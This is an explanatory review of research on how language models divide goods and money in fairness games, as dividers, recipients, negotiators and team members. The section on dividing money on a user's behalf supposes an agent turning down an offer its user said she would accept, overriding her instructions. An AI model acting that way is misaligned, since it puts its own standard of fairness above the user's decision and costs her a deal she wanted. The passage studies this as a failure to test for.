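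### Dividing goods among several people

Real allocation problems often involve indivisible objects that people value differently. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave ten such problems to four 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and compared their answers with those of people in an earlier experiment. The models had to find the fairest division and answered each problem 100 times.

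"Fair" can mean several things in these problems. In one example, Ana values items A, B and C at 45, 20 and 35, while Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Ana gets | Ben gets | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| A | B | 45 | 40 | Neither prefers what the other has |
| C | A | 35 | 35 | Both are equally well off |
| A | B and C | 45 | 65 | The worse-off person has as much as possible |
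| A and C | B | 80 | 40 | The total is as large as possible |

Economists call the division in the top row envy-free. The equal division isn't envy-free, because Ana would rather have item A than item C.

People often chose the equal division even when it left everyone with less. In one problem where a single division made everyone exactly equal, people proposed it in 33 percent of their answers, GPT-4o proposed it in one of its 100 answers, and the other models never did. The models instead favored efficient divisions, in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, or envy-free ones. The preference for efficient divisions distinguishes the models from people more clearly, since only Claude proposed envy-free divisions more often than people did (51 percent compared with 44 percent).

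In another experiment in the study, Hosseini and Khanna offered the models a menu of the divisions that people had proposed most often, and GPT-4o and Claude mostly picked the equal one. This makes it harder to conclude that the models give little weight to equality. The gap between what the models propose and what they choose is clearest in a problem with three people, three items and 5 units of money. Giving each person one item leaves them with values of 45, 40 and 45, and the money then brings the second person up to 45. GPT-4o proposed this solution in 8 percent of its answers but selected it from the menu more than 60 percent of the time.

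GPT-4o and Claude therefore seem to have recognized equal divisions as fair but failed to find them. Their explanations support this: the models often handed out items one by one to whoever valued them highly, and made mistakes when comparing values. Gemini and Llama almost never picked the equal division even from the menu, so difficulty in finding it can't fully explain their choices.

The equal split of $100 in the dictator game is obvious, so the game doesn't test whether a model can find an equal division when doing so is harder. A model that gives $50 every time could still divide an inheritance very unequally, even if it applies the same standard of fairness.

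### Judging its own share

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, as recipients. The model played one of four pirates who had divided ten items of treasure, and it judged whether its share was acceptable. In one example, the treasure was worth $236 to the model and its share was worth $73, which is more than a quarter of the total. In some versions, the model instead said whether it wanted to keep its share or swap with another pirate, and keeping it counted as accepting. Each model answered the same 1,500 questions that 150 people had answered.

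The table shows how often people and four of the models accepted their share. The figures for what the judge could see and the figures for the question asked cover different divisions.

| Judge | Saw only its own share (%) | Saw every share (%) | Asked if acceptable (%) | Asked whether to swap (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 80 | 86 | 73 | 31 |
| Phi-4 14B | 36 | 69 | 63 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33 | 14 | 25 | 46 |
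| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 19 | 28 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33 | 19 | 30 | 26 |

Most models were much stricter than people, and the strongest reasoning models were among the strictest. They almost always accepted envy-free divisions and almost never accepted divisions that met only weaker forms of fairness, while people's answers were more mixed. More capable models did not match people's answers more closely. Phi-4 matched individual people's answers 67 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

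Han, Hosseini and colleagues also looked at which swaps the models made when they knew how much each swap would help or hurt the other pirate. All the models took more than 80 percent of the swaps that benefited both sides, while people took fewer than half. Most models never made a swap that left them worse off and the other pirate better off, but a substantial share of people did. Phi-4 and two Gemini 2.5 models were also more likely than people to make swaps that benefited only themselves.

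People made some swaps that left them worse off, which the researchers interpret as concern for others. But some of these swaps may have been mistakes, since the same people passed up more than half of the swaps that would have helped everyone. The models' refusals to make swaps that left them worse off are easier to interpret, because the models consistently took the swaps that benefited them.

The wording of the question probably explains part of the self-interest. "Would you like to swap?" is about what the model would like, whereas a dictator prompt is about how much it gives. When asked whether to swap, the three models whose reasoning the researchers examined mostly wrote about their own payoff, unless the division was envy-free. When they saw only their own share and had to judge whether it was acceptable, they mostly checked whether it was worth at least a quarter of the total.

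### How strict recipients can be generous dictators

A model could be both strict and generous if it follows a rule that nobody should get less than anyone else. Such a model would give half when it is the dictator and object when it is a recipient and another pirate has a better share.

Altruism explains the swaps less well. A dictator who splits $100 equally because she counts both payoffs equally would also make any swap in which the other pirate gains more than she loses. Most models never made a swap at their own expense. The published rates don't separate swaps by how much the other pirate gains, so modest altruism remains possible.

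The results may also conflict less than they seem to, because not every model in this study is generous in the dictator game. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave well under half in the experiment by Polachek and colleagues, although its prompt included an argument for keeping the money. A mismatch between tasks wouldn't be surprising either, since Abels and colleagues found that preferences estimated from simple choice tasks didn't carry over even to other games. Researchers would have to give the same models both the dictator game and the swaps to settle this.

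### Dividing money on a user's behalf

A model this strict could negotiate badly for its user. If GPT-5.6 Terra judged offers in a negotiation the way it judged its treasure, it would turn down many shares that most people would accept. Han, Hosseini and colleagues point out that an exactly fair division of indivisible goods often doesn't exist, so an agent that insists on one may block an agreement that would have left everyone better off.

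It's less obvious how such an agent should behave. Niszczota and Antoniou's British participants considered the equal split most appropriate for both people and models. But on a scale from −1 to 1, they rated that split 0.20 lower when a model made it for a user than when a person made it. A gift of £4 out of £10 scored 0.21 lower, so people can't have been objecting only to stinginess. They may have disliked leaving such a decision to a model. For gifts of £8 or more, the ratings didn't differ reliably.

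In October 2025, 1,505 people in the United States answered questions about rejecting offers in the ultimatum game. They found it about as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on a user's behalf as for a person to reject it. They were more tolerant of people who rejected a model's offers than of people who rejected a person's, but the difference was reliable only for offers of more than half. For low offers, their tolerance did not differ significantly between the two.

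These ratings show what the public considers appropriate, and the participants had no share in the money. A user may want something else, so a realistic test would give the agent her instructions, such as the lowest offer she will accept, and count how often it overrides them. For example, an agent that turns down $30 after its user has said she will accept $25 has failed her, regardless of what the public thinks of a 30 percent offer.

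### From games to teams with a shared budget

Very few studies have directly tested whether games predict what models do in a realistic task. There appears to be no published test that gives many models a dictator game and then a task in which they can keep resources or give them up. The closest study is *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, April 2026). Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens write that no earlier work had made this kind of comparison.

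Forty-one open-weight models played six cooperation games, including a public goods game. Copies of each model then worked in four teams, one after another, to analyze a dataset and write a scientific report. The teams shared a budget of between 50 cents and $10, which paid for the text they read and wrote. If the early teams spent too much, the later ones couldn't finish. Another model scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

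The researchers conclude that cooperative models write better reports, even after accounting for model size and scores on three ability tests, but their estimates are more mixed. The table shows how report scores changed when a model showed one standard deviation more of a given behavior in a game, with the other variables in the analysis held constant.

| Behavior in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
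|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contributing to the group's pot (public goods) | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.27 |
| Making an effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's payoff | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Taking from a shared resource | −0.07 | +0.65 | +0.04 |
| Taking from a shared resource when others can punish | +0.02 | −0.52 | +0.31 |
| Withdrawing tokens for joint production | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |

Models that contributed more in the public goods game wrote less accurate and much less complete reports. In the two games about taking from a shared resource, the estimates for report quality largely cancel out, but a model that takes more in both games is predicted to write reports that are 0.35 more complete.

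Withdrawing tokens is the only behavior in the table that predicts lower scores on all three measures, and Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens treat it as greedy. But players need tokens to do their part of the work. According to the published formula, if all ten players withdraw the same whole number of tokens, both groups succeed only when that number is at least 6 out of 10. A model that withdraws very little therefore lets its group fail, so it's unclear whether the result favors cooperative models or uncooperative ones.

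The estimates are also less certain than they look. They come from 3,473 combinations of model and task conditions, but only 41 models, and the formula doesn't account for similarities among reports from the same model. Forty-one models provide little information for separating the roles of six games and five measures of ability and model type. The researchers claim only that the games and the reports are associated, not that cooperation improves the reports.

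They also prompted the models to think about what others believe and want. This made the models more cooperative in the games. In the science task, it made the reports slightly more complete but no more accurate and no better in quality. Even a clear effect on the reports would be weak evidence of generosity, because all the teams want the same report. A better measure would be how much of the budget the early teams leave for the later ones, and the system already tracks each team's spending.
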